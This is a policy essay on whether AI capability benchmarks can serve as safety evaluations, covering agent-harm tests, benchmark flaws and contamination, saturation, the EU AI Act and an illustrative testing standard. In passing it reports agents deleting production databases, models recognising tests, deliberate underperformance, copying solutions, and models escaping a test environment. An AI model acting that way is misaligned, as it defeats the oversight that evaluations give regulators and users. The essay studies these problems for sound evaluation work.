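| A | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | Safe |
| B | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | Unsafe |
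| C | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | Unsafe |
| D | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | Excluded |
| E | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | Safe |

The agent is unsafe on two of the four pairs that count, so its score is 50%. If pair D counted as safe, the score would fall to 40%.

This exclusion can change which model looks safer. With the Mini-SWE-agent harness, the small model Qwen3.5-4B passed 62.3% of the twins and caused harm on 97.7% of the pairs that counted. GPT-5.5 passed 98.6% of the twins and caused harm on 68.4% of the pairs that counted. Counting all the excluded pairs as safe would have lowered the harm rates to 61% for Qwen and 67% for GPT-5.5, making the weaker model look safer.

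Agents that do equally well on the twins can also differ widely in how often they cause harm. In OpenAI's Codex harness, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed 97.2% of the twins, but Qwen3.8-Max caused harm on 24.3% of the pairs that counted and GPT-5.6 Sol on 63.6%. The lowest harm rate was 18.7%, from Qwen3.8-Max in another harness.

These percentages are not the chance of harm in a single run. If an agent caused harm in 10% of runs on every task, and the runs were independent, it would fail about 34% of the pairs. The tasks contain deliberate traps, and the harnesses ran with permission checks switched off, so the results don't show how often customers would suffer harm. An agent may fail a twin because it refuses a harmless request, which removes that pair from its score, so two agents' scores can be based on somewhat different tasks.

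The benchmark is fairly affordable to run but laborious to build. Testing each combination of model and harness takes 1,696 runs and roughly 180 million tokens. This would stay within the JRC's $1,000 limit at an average price below about $5.50 per million tokens. The builders had to create 424 environments and write a program to check the outcome in each. Adding twins to an existing coding benchmark would take similar work and at least double the number of runs.

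### Would developers still want to run the tests?

Developers have some commercial reasons to measure these behaviours. Qu and colleagues cite a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025 and a Cursor agent that erased a company's main database and its backup in 2026. Customers would presumably pay for an agent that is less likely to do this. Do and colleagues gave agents extra guidelines and purpose-built tools, which reduced misbehaviour by 52% in smolagents and 32% in OpenHands while improving task completion. They count failing the task as misbehaviour, which may partly explain why the two measures improved together, but a developer would still welcome both improvements.

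Caution can also make an agent less useful to a customer who wants to leave it working overnight, because the agent may stop to ask permission. The system prompt in Codex tells the agent to keep going until it has fully resolved the request, while Mini-SWE-agent has no such instruction. GLM-5.3 passed 96.2% of the twins in both harnesses, but in Codex it caused harm on 77.0% of the pairs that counted, compared with 28.4% in Mini-SWE-agent. The instruction may not fully explain this gap, because the harnesses differ in other ways and the gap for Qwen3.8-27B was only four percentage points.

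A developer might therefore run the safety checks privately and publish only the coding score, especially after the headlines about Grok 4.1's sycophancy. Benchmark maintainers could make this harder by giving credit only when an agent completes the task without a violation. Suppose one agent completes 90% of tasks but commits violations in 10% of those successes, while another completes 85% and commits violations in 1%. Their scores would be 81% and about 84%, so the more careful agent would rank higher. Maintainers should still publish the completion and violation rates separately, since a very capable agent could otherwise make up for frequent violations by completing more tasks.

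Performance benchmarks can only reveal harm that might occur during useful work. A coding task gives an agent natural opportunities to delete files, leak passwords or lie about its results, but not to copy itself to another server or help make a pathogen. Developers would still have to test for those dangers separately.

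## Do scores stay reliable once safety rules depend on them?

Developers normally want high benchmark scores because they help sell models. But if a safety rule imposes outside tests, stricter security or a later release on models that score above some limit, a developer whose model is near the limit may prefer to score just below it. Benchmarks also become outdated, usually much faster than laws change. A regulator could address both problems by rerunning the tests itself and replacing them often. A fixed limit on a score that developers measure themselves would probably become unreliable within a year or two.

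According to Goodhart's law, a measure loses its value once people start aiming for it. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, argue that performance benchmarks and safety tests both face this problem. They draw on an earlier list of four ways it can happen, which for a benchmark would look roughly like this:

- Picking the highest of many scores partly rewards luck.
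- A score may track ability among ordinary models but not among the very strongest.
- A developer may raise the score directly, for example by training on the questions, without improving the ability.
- Someone with an interest in the result may manipulate it.

Ulurmak and Kurban warn that a suspicious score doesn't show which of these has happened. A regulator would need to find out, because repeating a test reduces the effect of luck but does little about manipulation.

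### Would a low score put off customers?

Hobbhahn and colleagues expect that a developer trying to avoid the EU's stricter rules would either train its model to do worse or test a capable model badly. A regulator shouldn't worry much about a model trained to be worse at everything, since it really is less capable, but should worry about one that does worse only on the test.

"Using Performance Benchmarks as AI Safety Evaluations" predicts that a developer trying to avoid safety rules would deliberately score low on the benchmark that lowers its overall result the most. The paper's staged screen makes this fairly easy, since GPT-4o would have escaped it by scoring nine points lower on MMLU-Pro, the first test.

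Their main reply is that developers use these same benchmarks to show off their models, so a low score would harm a company's reputation. They also propose banning developers from training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and having the regulator look for violations through statistical analysis and whistleblower reports. The regulator would also prescribe how to run each test. If it used a developer's stated methods and got a much better result, the regulator's result would count.

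The regulator could also keep some questions hidden. If a model answers 60% of the public questions correctly but 72% of 400 equally difficult hidden ones, the gap is unlikely to be chance, because the standard error on 400 questions is about two percentage points. A similar gap in favor of the public questions would suggest that the developer had trained on them. But hidden questions would not help the regulator detect a developer that used poor tools or prompts on both sets.

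The argument about reputation works only if customers see the low score and care about it. A company could send the regulator a low score privately and advertise a higher one from another run. The regulator could prevent most of this by publishing the scores it receives, since the company would then have to explain the difference.

The company might have a truthful explanation for the gap, though, if it used simpler tools for the regulator's test. For tests of agents, the JRC proposal requires only a command line, Python and a way to edit files. The setup affects scores a good deal. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, models' scores rose significantly after the group upgraded its tools, test environments and token limits for that benchmark in February 2026. A company could therefore report a low score with basic tools and advertise a high one with its own product, without lying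 about either. The regulator would not catch this by repeating the company's stated methods, because it would get the same low score.

Published scores often come with too little detail to settle such differences. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, discusses coding results from September 2026 that appeared to put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6, with Claude Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie doubts that the ranking is so simple and complains that companies often disclose very little about their prompts, tools and methods. Some also leave out tasks that don't run properly on their computers, but this probably matters less. Epoch AI drops 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 points.

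Reputation is less of a safeguard for an unreleased model, which has no customers to put off. This gap is serious because a company could use the model to speed up its own AI research long before anyone outside it sees the model. Whistleblowers and evaluators working inside the company would be a better safeguard.

Customers also ignore many of the benchmarks that matter most for safety. A poor score on a virology test is unlikely to lose a company many sales, and the company could even present it as a sign that the model is safe. Companies also stop advertising scores on benchmarks that were once popular, and a low score then does them little harm. GPQA, which the JRC's worked example relies on, had disappeared from Anthropic's system card by September 2026.

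A company could exploit these weaknesses, but they aren't evidence that any company has. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that it had reached a serious threshold in its safety framework. But each company had written its own thresholds and had more control over the consequences than it would have under a law.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

A developer that wants an accurate score may still not get one. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair problems chosen from 1,699 candidates, each of which three experts had checked independently. Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped using the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

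OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, after the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one.

They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the model had no way to determine. One set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description did not mention, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

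About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, are flawed. Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5–10%. If none of those 82 could be solved legitimately, the highest score a model could earn on the rest would be 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that.

Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the flawed problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled which version of the software had introduced it. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had improved over the previous six months. Memory could therefore affect scores as much as that improvement did, though this doesn't mean that memory caused the improvement.

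OpenAI then looked for contamination more systematically. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns, varying its approach. GPT-5 was given the correct answer, so another AI model checked that it had not revealed too much. For some problems, all three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given little more than its ID. This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the benchmark in training, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores.

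Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, which may lead to unnecessary precautions. Unfair tests make a model look less capable than it is, so an assessor could mistake a plateau near 81% for a limit on what AI can do. If a law had set its threshold at 85%, a model that was excellent at programming but had never seen the problems might have stayed below it, while a weaker model that remembered them well could have crossed it.

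OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit in which a reviewer judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable and told the benchmark's maintainers, who did not reply.

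OpenAI's review with AI agents identified 200 broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. A model that scores 80.3% fails only about 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the broken ones. Some of these had tests so lax that an incomplete answer would pass. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Epoch AI tries to prevent such copying on SWE-bench Verified by deleting the later records and blocking internet access.

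Encouragingly, better models make such faults easier to find. OpenAI used AI agents to inspect the code, run the tests and study failed attempts, and the agents' findings broadly agreed with those of human engineers. A regulator could therefore audit a benchmark before relying on it, at less cost than a few years ago. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) calls for every published ranking to come with the results of such an audit.

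### How long does a benchmark last?

A good benchmark typically stays useful for about eighteen months. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast with people who build benchmarks, the host estimates that most last for months and very good ones for a year or two. GPQA came out at the end of 2023 and lasted about two years. But models could already do many of the early tasks in MirrorCode before its release. That benchmark tests whether a model can rebuild an existing program without seeing its code.

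*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) found that at least one family of models had scored 80% or more on 27 of the 52 benchmarks it examined, including nearly all those from before 2025. But 80% is a crude cutoff, because a benchmark may still distinguish between models that score above it, or stop distinguishing between models below it if many of the questions are faulty.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, instead measured whether the best models' scores were too close together to tell the models apart. For each of 60 benchmarks, they compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in that gap:

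R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

Saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the scores are identical and approaches 0 as they spread out. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7.

How many benchmarks the study finds saturated depends heavily on how it treats test size. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions when they calculated the uncertainty, so a test of 500 questions counts as about 22. If the best model scored 95% on that test and the fifth-best 92%, the saturation index would be 0.85, which counts as high. With all 500 questions, it would be only 0.02. When they used the full number of questions for every benchmark, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The order from most to least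 saturated changed much less, so the study is better evidence about which benchmarks last than about how many are already saturated.

Larger benchmarks tended to be less saturated, and those written by experts held up better than others of similar age. About 43% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, though this difference could be due to chance. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to draw a firm conclusion. Hidden questions would still help a regulator detect training on the public ones.

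In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) warn that fixed lists of benchmarks in governance may be especially vulnerable because officials often can't update them fast enough. Their example of a high-stakes decision that benchmarks inform is classifying a model as having systemic risk under Article 51 of the EU AI Act.

How much saturation matters depends on what the legal threshold is for. If a score only decides which models need closer testing, a saturated benchmark can still work, though some models will be tested unnecessarily. Epoch AI's Greg Burnham points out that even a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release is informative, because it shows that they can do that kind of task. But a saturated benchmark can't identify the most advanced models, which the EU's definition requires.

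A limit that no model can fairly reach is more dangerous, because a regulator might never notice that the rule had stopped working. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator lower a benchmark's assumed maximum to allow for faulty questions, so that their one-point rule for retiring saturated benchmarks applies sooner. This would not have been enough for SWE-bench Verified, because nobody knew before the audit that its maximum might be 83.6%, and even then the best score was almost three points below that.

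The regulator also has to keep its reference model up to date. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the group's capability index for about a year from March 2023, but no later model has led for much more than three months. With updates every six months, as the JRC proposes, the leading model at one update would usually lose its lead well before the next.

Small differences around a threshold are also hard to interpret. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A regulator who relies on such work may not know whether a model scoring just above the threshold is more capable than one scoring just below it.

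### Learning more from saturated benchmarks

When two models solve the same problems, evaluators can still compare how they did it. One might go straight to the fault in a program while the other tries ten repairs before finding one that works. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), an October study by researchers from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, tested whether these differences could predict how well a model would do on harder problems. They used transcripts, the full records of each model's work, and a method called pairwise judging:

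1. The researchers took seven or eight models from one half-year as references. They treated a problem as saturated if the three best reference models all solved it.
2. They then took eight models from the next half-year and kept only their correct solutions to saturated problems. The scores on these problems were no help, since every answer was right.
3. An AI judge compared a new model's transcript with a reference model's and assessed which showed greater ability.
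4. The researchers used the reference models' known abilities to turn these comparisons into an estimate for the new model, and checked it against the new model's results on the harder problems.

The problems came from benchmarks including GPQA, SWE-bench and Cybench. The table gives the average squared error for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, so lower numbers are better. The baseline assumes that each new model is as capable as the average reference model.

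| Field | Baseline | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Hacking | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

The typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5 units on the ability scale, but the improvement was statistically clear only in coding and hacking. The baseline is also easy to beat because it ignores progress between half-years. An assessor who expected recent progress to continue would probably do better than the baseline, though perhaps not as well as the judge.

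The judge did worse when it scored each transcript separately instead of comparing two. Its average error was then 1.01, not reliably better than the baseline. Hiding the model's written reasoning from the judge also made the error three to four times as large in coding, hacking and science. This could be a problem for outside evaluators, because companies often don't release that reasoning. But even without it, comparing pairs of transcripts beat the baseline on all six commercial models that the researchers tested on coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

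The method failed badly on the reasoning models that arrived in early 2025. When the researchers repeated the experiment for that period, using models from late 2024 as references, the error in mathematics was 0.24 for three ordinary models but 6.20 for five reasoning models, whose ability the judge underestimated by two to three units. Hiding the long reasoning in the transcripts from the judge reduced the error to 3.37, so that reasoning may explain some of the error but not all of it.

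A safety assessor would most want a warning when a new way of building models brings a sudden jump in ability. Pairwise judging may be useful for ranking similar models after a benchmark has saturated, but a low estimate from it would be a poor reason to exempt a new kind of model from closer testing. If a rule depended on transcripts, developers would also have a reason to train their models to produce less impressive transcripts.

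### Models that recognise a test

A model can also make a score misleading without its developer's help. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that models are recognising tests more often and increasingly exploiting loopholes in them. They warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

Measures of propensity are probably the most vulnerable. If a model misbehaved in 5% of real tasks but recognised 80% of tests and always behaved well in those, its measured rate of misbehaviour would be only 1%. The same problem casts doubt on Claude Fable 5.2's good results in Anthropic's tests.

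A capability score is harder to distort in this way, because the model would have to do badly on purpose. Developers usually train models to succeed at coding and mathematics, so a model that recognises a coding test will normally still try to pass it. A model could start to underperform deliberately if it learned that high scores on certain tests lead to restrictions and it had a goal those restrictions would block. An evaluator could not rule this out from the score alone.

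An evaluator who checks for deleted files or false reports in ordinary coding tasks might see more natural behaviour than in an invented scenario with an obvious temptation, because the tasks look more like real work. But a model that can recite a SWE-bench problem from its ID can presumably recognise that problem as a test. It would be safer to put such checks in new tasks of the same kind than in a famous benchmark.

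### Do safety benchmarks speed up AI progress?

Some people concerned about AI safety object to promoting performance benchmarks at all. A developer can use a good test of AI research skill to find its model's weaknesses and then train the model to do better. An impressive result may also attract investors. The benefit to safety is less certain, because it depends on a government or company acting on the score.

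The usual reply is that leading developers already have their own tests and compete on the popular public ones. They would therefore learn little from another public benchmark, but governments and outside researchers would learn a good deal about how fast AI is improving. Another public benchmark could also make regulation easier to pass. A legislator who doubts that AI will ever be dangerous might accept a rule that takes effect only if models reach a stated level of ability.

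This reply is convincing for benchmarks that developers already use. Companies had commercial reasons to build models that code better before anyone suggested using coding scores for safety, and a rule that attaches obligations to a high score would, if anything, give them less reason to seek one. The rapid rise in scores on SWE-Bench Pro shows how quickly developers can improve on a benchmark, but OpenAI's recommendation may have had little to do with it.

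The objection is stronger for new tests. If test authors sell tasks to companies for reinforcement learning, as BlueDot Impact suggests, they directly help improve the models. That may be worthwhile when the skill is defending a computer network, but it is harder to justify for general AI research. Most companies have no commercial reason to train for high scores on public tests of weapons knowledge, but someone who wanted a dangerous model could use the questions as a guide. The case for keeping those questions private is therefore strong, even if privacy does nothing to delay saturation.

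## What would a standard requiring dual-purpose evaluations say?

The EU's AI Act lets regulators use benchmark scores to decide which models face stricter rules. But neither that law nor the frontier AI laws of California and New York name a benchmark or a score. A standard that named them would have to settle questions that existing rules mostly leave to developers, such as which tests count, which version of a model to test, and what happens after a high score.

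### Benchmarks in the AI Act

Article 51 of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, classifies a general-purpose model with "high impact capabilities" as having systemic risk. Regulators may use benchmarks, among other tools, to establish that a model has such capabilities. The Act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them.

The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power. When it does, it must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which the compliance company Holistic AI reproduces online. One criterion covers benchmarks and other capability evaluations. The others include the model's size, training data and number of users.

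Article 51 also requires the Commission to update the thresholds and add benchmarks when technology makes this necessary. It would do so through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a full legislative process. The Joint Research Centre's scoring method could enter the law this way, and the Centre said in October 2025 that it expected its studies to inform policy.

The Commission had shown no sign of adopting the method by early December 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February that gave reviewing the compute threshold higher priority than the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to updating even the compute threshold, although experts and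 EU governments had urged it to. The consolidated text of 27 July still contains the 10^25 figure and names no benchmark.

### When the Code of Practice allows less testing

Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, and can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they have done so. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, describes two levels of testing. During development, the company runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at points it chooses in advance, for example each time training compute doubles. The results can lead to a broader assessment, so ordinary benchmarks could already serve as a screen at this stage. Before release, the company must complete a full assessment with state-of-the-art methods.

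The final text does allow less testing for a model that scores no higher than a safe reference model, but the exemption is narrower than it sounds. The new model must meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause harm.
- On every relevant lightweight benchmark, the model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin. The benchmarks must cover both general ability and abilities specific to the risk.
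- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

If a model qualifies, its developer can skip independent outside testing before release and doesn't have to give outside researchers free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. It must still run its own evaluations. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) adds that the developer need not publish a summary of its safety report.

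This is the clearest case of a rule that accepts performance scores as safety evidence. These scores count only alongside risk-specific scores and the developer's wider knowledge of the model, which seems sensible given how poorly general ability predicts behaviour. Two details are weaker. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference without the full assessment, as long as there is no good reason to think it unsafe. The developer may also disregard minor increases in capability. The text does not clearly prevent an exempted model from later becoming the reference for another, so these increases could add up.

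The Code also relies on a capability comparison in its security commitment, which a developer need not meet for a model that is less capable than at least one model with public weights. The text doesn't explain how to compare the two. A capability index would be the obvious tool, but a model could score lower on it than the public model and still be better at hacking.

Following the Code does not guarantee that a company has complied with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, and the Commission has not requested one for general-purpose models. It requested standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023, and the first came out in October 2026. That took more than three years, about twice as long as a good benchmark stays useful. A binding standard should therefore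 list its benchmarks in a separate document that the authority can change quickly.

### Rules in the United States

Rules can require a company to test its models, disclose the results or follow its own safety policy. The EU's rules include some version of all three. California's SB 53 relies mainly on the last two. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law does not prescribe the tests. New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach and was due to take effect in January 2027.

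A law that requires a company to follow its own policy is only as strict as that policy. The state can enforce a promise to pause at a particular score more easily than a promise to consider all the evidence, so the law may discourage companies from putting numbers in their frameworks.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists its signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and standards for internal controls and board reviews are to follow in January. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of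 accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as telling companies to police themselves. Binding rules may follow, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering them.

US guidance on benchmarks is also voluntary. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST thinks benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money, an argument close to the one for dual-purpose evaluation. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, published its own advice in July, but did not cover how to interpret results or test safeguards. A regulator could take much of its testing procedure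 from these documents, but would still have to decide what a score means for safety.

### An illustrative standard

The standard below is an illustration. No government has proposed it as a whole, though most of its clauses build on existing rules or published recommendations.

> 1. The authority publishes a list of about ten short tests and reviews it every six months. At least half are benchmarks that developers already use. The rest include a test for each major dangerous capability and a coding test that records unauthorised actions.

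The authority chooses the tests because a developer would be tempted to choose tests that suit its model. The mix of tests follows the Code's exemption, which requires both general and risk-specific benchmarks. The six-month review comes from Hobbhahn and colleagues. Before listing a test, the authority would have engineers or AI agents audit it for the kinds of faults that ruined SWE-bench Verified.

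The authority would also keep some questions hidden. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a similar NIST programme, which tests models on data they have not seen, starting with large models that handle both images and text. When the authority replaces a test, developers should run both the old and new versions for one period. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a change in the scores came from the models or from the test.

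> 2. The developer tests two versions of the model, one with the fewest safeguards and one with the safeguards it plans to release.

Suppose a model scores 5% on a virology test because it refuses most of the questions. A single test of the released version can't show whether the model would score 6% or 60% without its safeguards. At 6%, the model would be poor at virology even without them, but at 60%, the safeguards would be all that stops a user from getting expert answers. An attacker who bypassed the safeguards or stole the model could then get those answers too.

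The Code already contains most of this clause. It tells developers to give evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and to measure how well the safeguards hold up under attack. For a model with public weights, the version without safeguards matters most, because users can often remove safeguards with further training. The coding test needs the released version in its usual harness, because a harness can greatly change how often an agent oversteps.

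> 3. The developer runs the tests before using the model widely inside the company, before releasing it, after any major upgrade, and every six months while it is among the company's most capable models. A model that the developer expects to stay well below the reference model needs only the pre-release tests.

Under the Code, the full assessment is due before a model goes on the market. A company might have used the model for months by then. The lighter tests should come earlier, but the company decides when.

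A model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Testing before internal use would not prevent every such incident, but the company would learn how secure an environment it needs. EU law may already cover some unreleased models. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a company can't assume a model is exempt from the AI Act just because the company never releases it. California also requires large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

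> 4. The developer runs each test with a standard setup and again with its own best tools and prompts. The higher score counts, as does any higher score the developer advertises.

The standard set-up makes models comparable, and the second run better shows what a skilled user could achieve. The Code requires developers to match both the skill of likely attackers and the tools customers will use. It doesn't require a common set-up, so two companies could both follow it and produce scores that aren't comparable.

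Counting advertised scores would stop a company from reporting a score of 80% to customers and 60% to the regulator. The clause should also require the developer to raise the token limit and repeat the test if the model leaves more than, say, 2% of questions unanswered because it ran out of tokens. That rule would have caught the error with DeepSeek-R1. The Code partly addresses this problem by requiring enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower scores.

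> 5. The developer sends every result to the authority before release, with the settings, the uncertainty and a random sample of transcripts. The authority publishes the scores, except any that would help an attacker.

This clause draws on STREAM, a standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in 2025 for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Under STREAM, a developer should explain what a test measures and how it relates to a threat. The developer should also report which version of the model it tested, how it elicited the model's ability, how people perform on the same test, and how the results affected its conclusion about risk. A reader can then judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. The same reporting would suit a coding benchmark, although the developer would need to explain the benchmark's link to a threat in more detail.

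Under the Code, companies should report similar details and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. But these reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. If the Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days late, so the public could have access to the model for three weeks before the Office sees the results.

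The authority could measure the uncertainty in benchmark scores with the statistical method in NIST's report AI 800-3. NIST applied the method to 22 language models' scores on three benchmarks, including GPQA-diamond, and found that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current practice.

> 6. The model must undergo closer testing if it might exceed the reference model on the combined general score or on any test of a dangerous capability, if it oversteps more often in the coding test, or if the developer specially trained it on chemical or biological data. Outside evaluators must have examined the reference model in depth.

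"Might exceed" means the score plus its margin of error reaches the threshold. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions. If the reference model scored 70% and a new model scores 66%, the margin on the new score is about 6.6 points, so the true score could be as high as 72.6% and the model needs closer testing. With the same score on a 1,000-question test, the margin would be about 2.9 points and the model would not need closer testing. Developers would therefore have a reason to support larger tests.

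Several triggers will also produce more false alarms than one. If each of five independent triggers had a 5% chance of going off by mistake, about 23% of harmless models would get closer testing. That may be acceptable if the next step is a few days with specialists, but not if every alarm leads to a trial costing nearly $2 million.

The last requirement stops small increases from accumulating over several releases, since an exempted model could not become the new reference. The clause also fixes the consequences of a score before anyone knows the result. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) complains that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. Lena's remedy is a public list of such choices, which would leave developers free to make them, whereas a fixed trigger takes some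 of them away.

A high score would lead only to closer testing. The developer would then apply its safety framework. Under the Code, the framework must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

> 7. A qualified outsider repeats two tests from each round, chosen at random, and reads a sample of transcripts from the others.

Repeating every test would double the cost, but repeating a random sample can deter cheating. If a developer has manipulated three of ten tests, an outsider who repeats two at random has a 53% chance of picking at least one of the three. Over four such rounds, the chance rises to about 95%. This assumes that repeating a manipulated test exposes the manipulation, which may not be true if the model is underperforming. Reading transcripts would help a little in that case.

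The accord's auditors could do this work if their contracts covered it. In Europe, the AI Office is considering evaluators with much more access. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, from 27 November 2026, invites experts to a January workshop on "embedded" evaluations, in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. It asks what these evaluators should be free to publish and when a company may redact their findings. Both questions matter here because METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration relied on evidence that readers could not see.

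### What the standard would cost

A rough estimate can use the JRC's ceiling of $1,000 and three days' set-up for each test, assuming that a day of staff time costs $1,000 and that checking and reporting each round takes five days. Each round covers two versions of the model in two set-ups, so the developer runs the ten tests four times, which costs up to $40,000.

The large developer in this example releases four models a year and tests each three times. All four need closer testing, which includes one run each of MLE-bench and PaperBench at the prices Hugging Face lists. The developer also shares the cost of two human trials a year with three other companies, using the $1.9 million that Active Site spent as the price. The small developer releases one model, which stays well below the reference.

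| Yearly cost | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Running the ten tests | $480,000 | $40,000 |
| Staff time | $90,000 | $35,000 |
| MLE-bench and PaperBench | $60,000 | None |
| Share of two human trials | $950,000 | None |
| **Total** | **$1.58 million** | **$75,000** |

The large developer's total is about 2 to 3% of Hugging Face's figure for the cost of training one leading model. Human trials account for 60% of the developer's total. The extra cost of the ten tests would be lower than the table shows, because the company already runs some of them and many cost far less than $1,000. The estimate leaves out the outsider's fees and any other specialist testing.

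It also leaves out delay, which may matter more to a large company than the cost. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations in the full assessment, but companies often plan a shorter gap between the end of training and release. The ten tests would take much less time than the full assessment, so the delay would mainly affect models that needed closer testing.

For the small developer, $75,000 could be a serious expense. Of that, $30,000 is the one-time cost of setting up the tests, most of which the authority could remove by supplying ready-to-run software. A small company whose model unexpectedly set off a trigger would face a larger expense, since even a quarter of one human trial costs $475,000. The Code lets small companies ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation, and a binding standard would probably need a fund for such cases.

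### The alternatives

A compute threshold can apply before a model exists, which no test can do. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that developers plan their use of computing power well in advance, so the AI Act expects them to know before they finish training a model that it will exceed the threshold. They have two weeks to notify the AI Office and can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. Compute is also hard to fake through the bad prompts or deliberate mistakes that can lower a test score. An authority that wants to inspect a company's security before training ends has to use a threshold like this.

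But compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold, which reflects the technology of 2023. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face the strictest duties, and they warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years. Meanwhile, most of 2026's Claude models fell below California's and New York's threshold. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose regular reviews of the threshold, which would help when too many models pass it. Capable models that fall below it are a harder problem, because a lower threshold would also catch many much less capable models.

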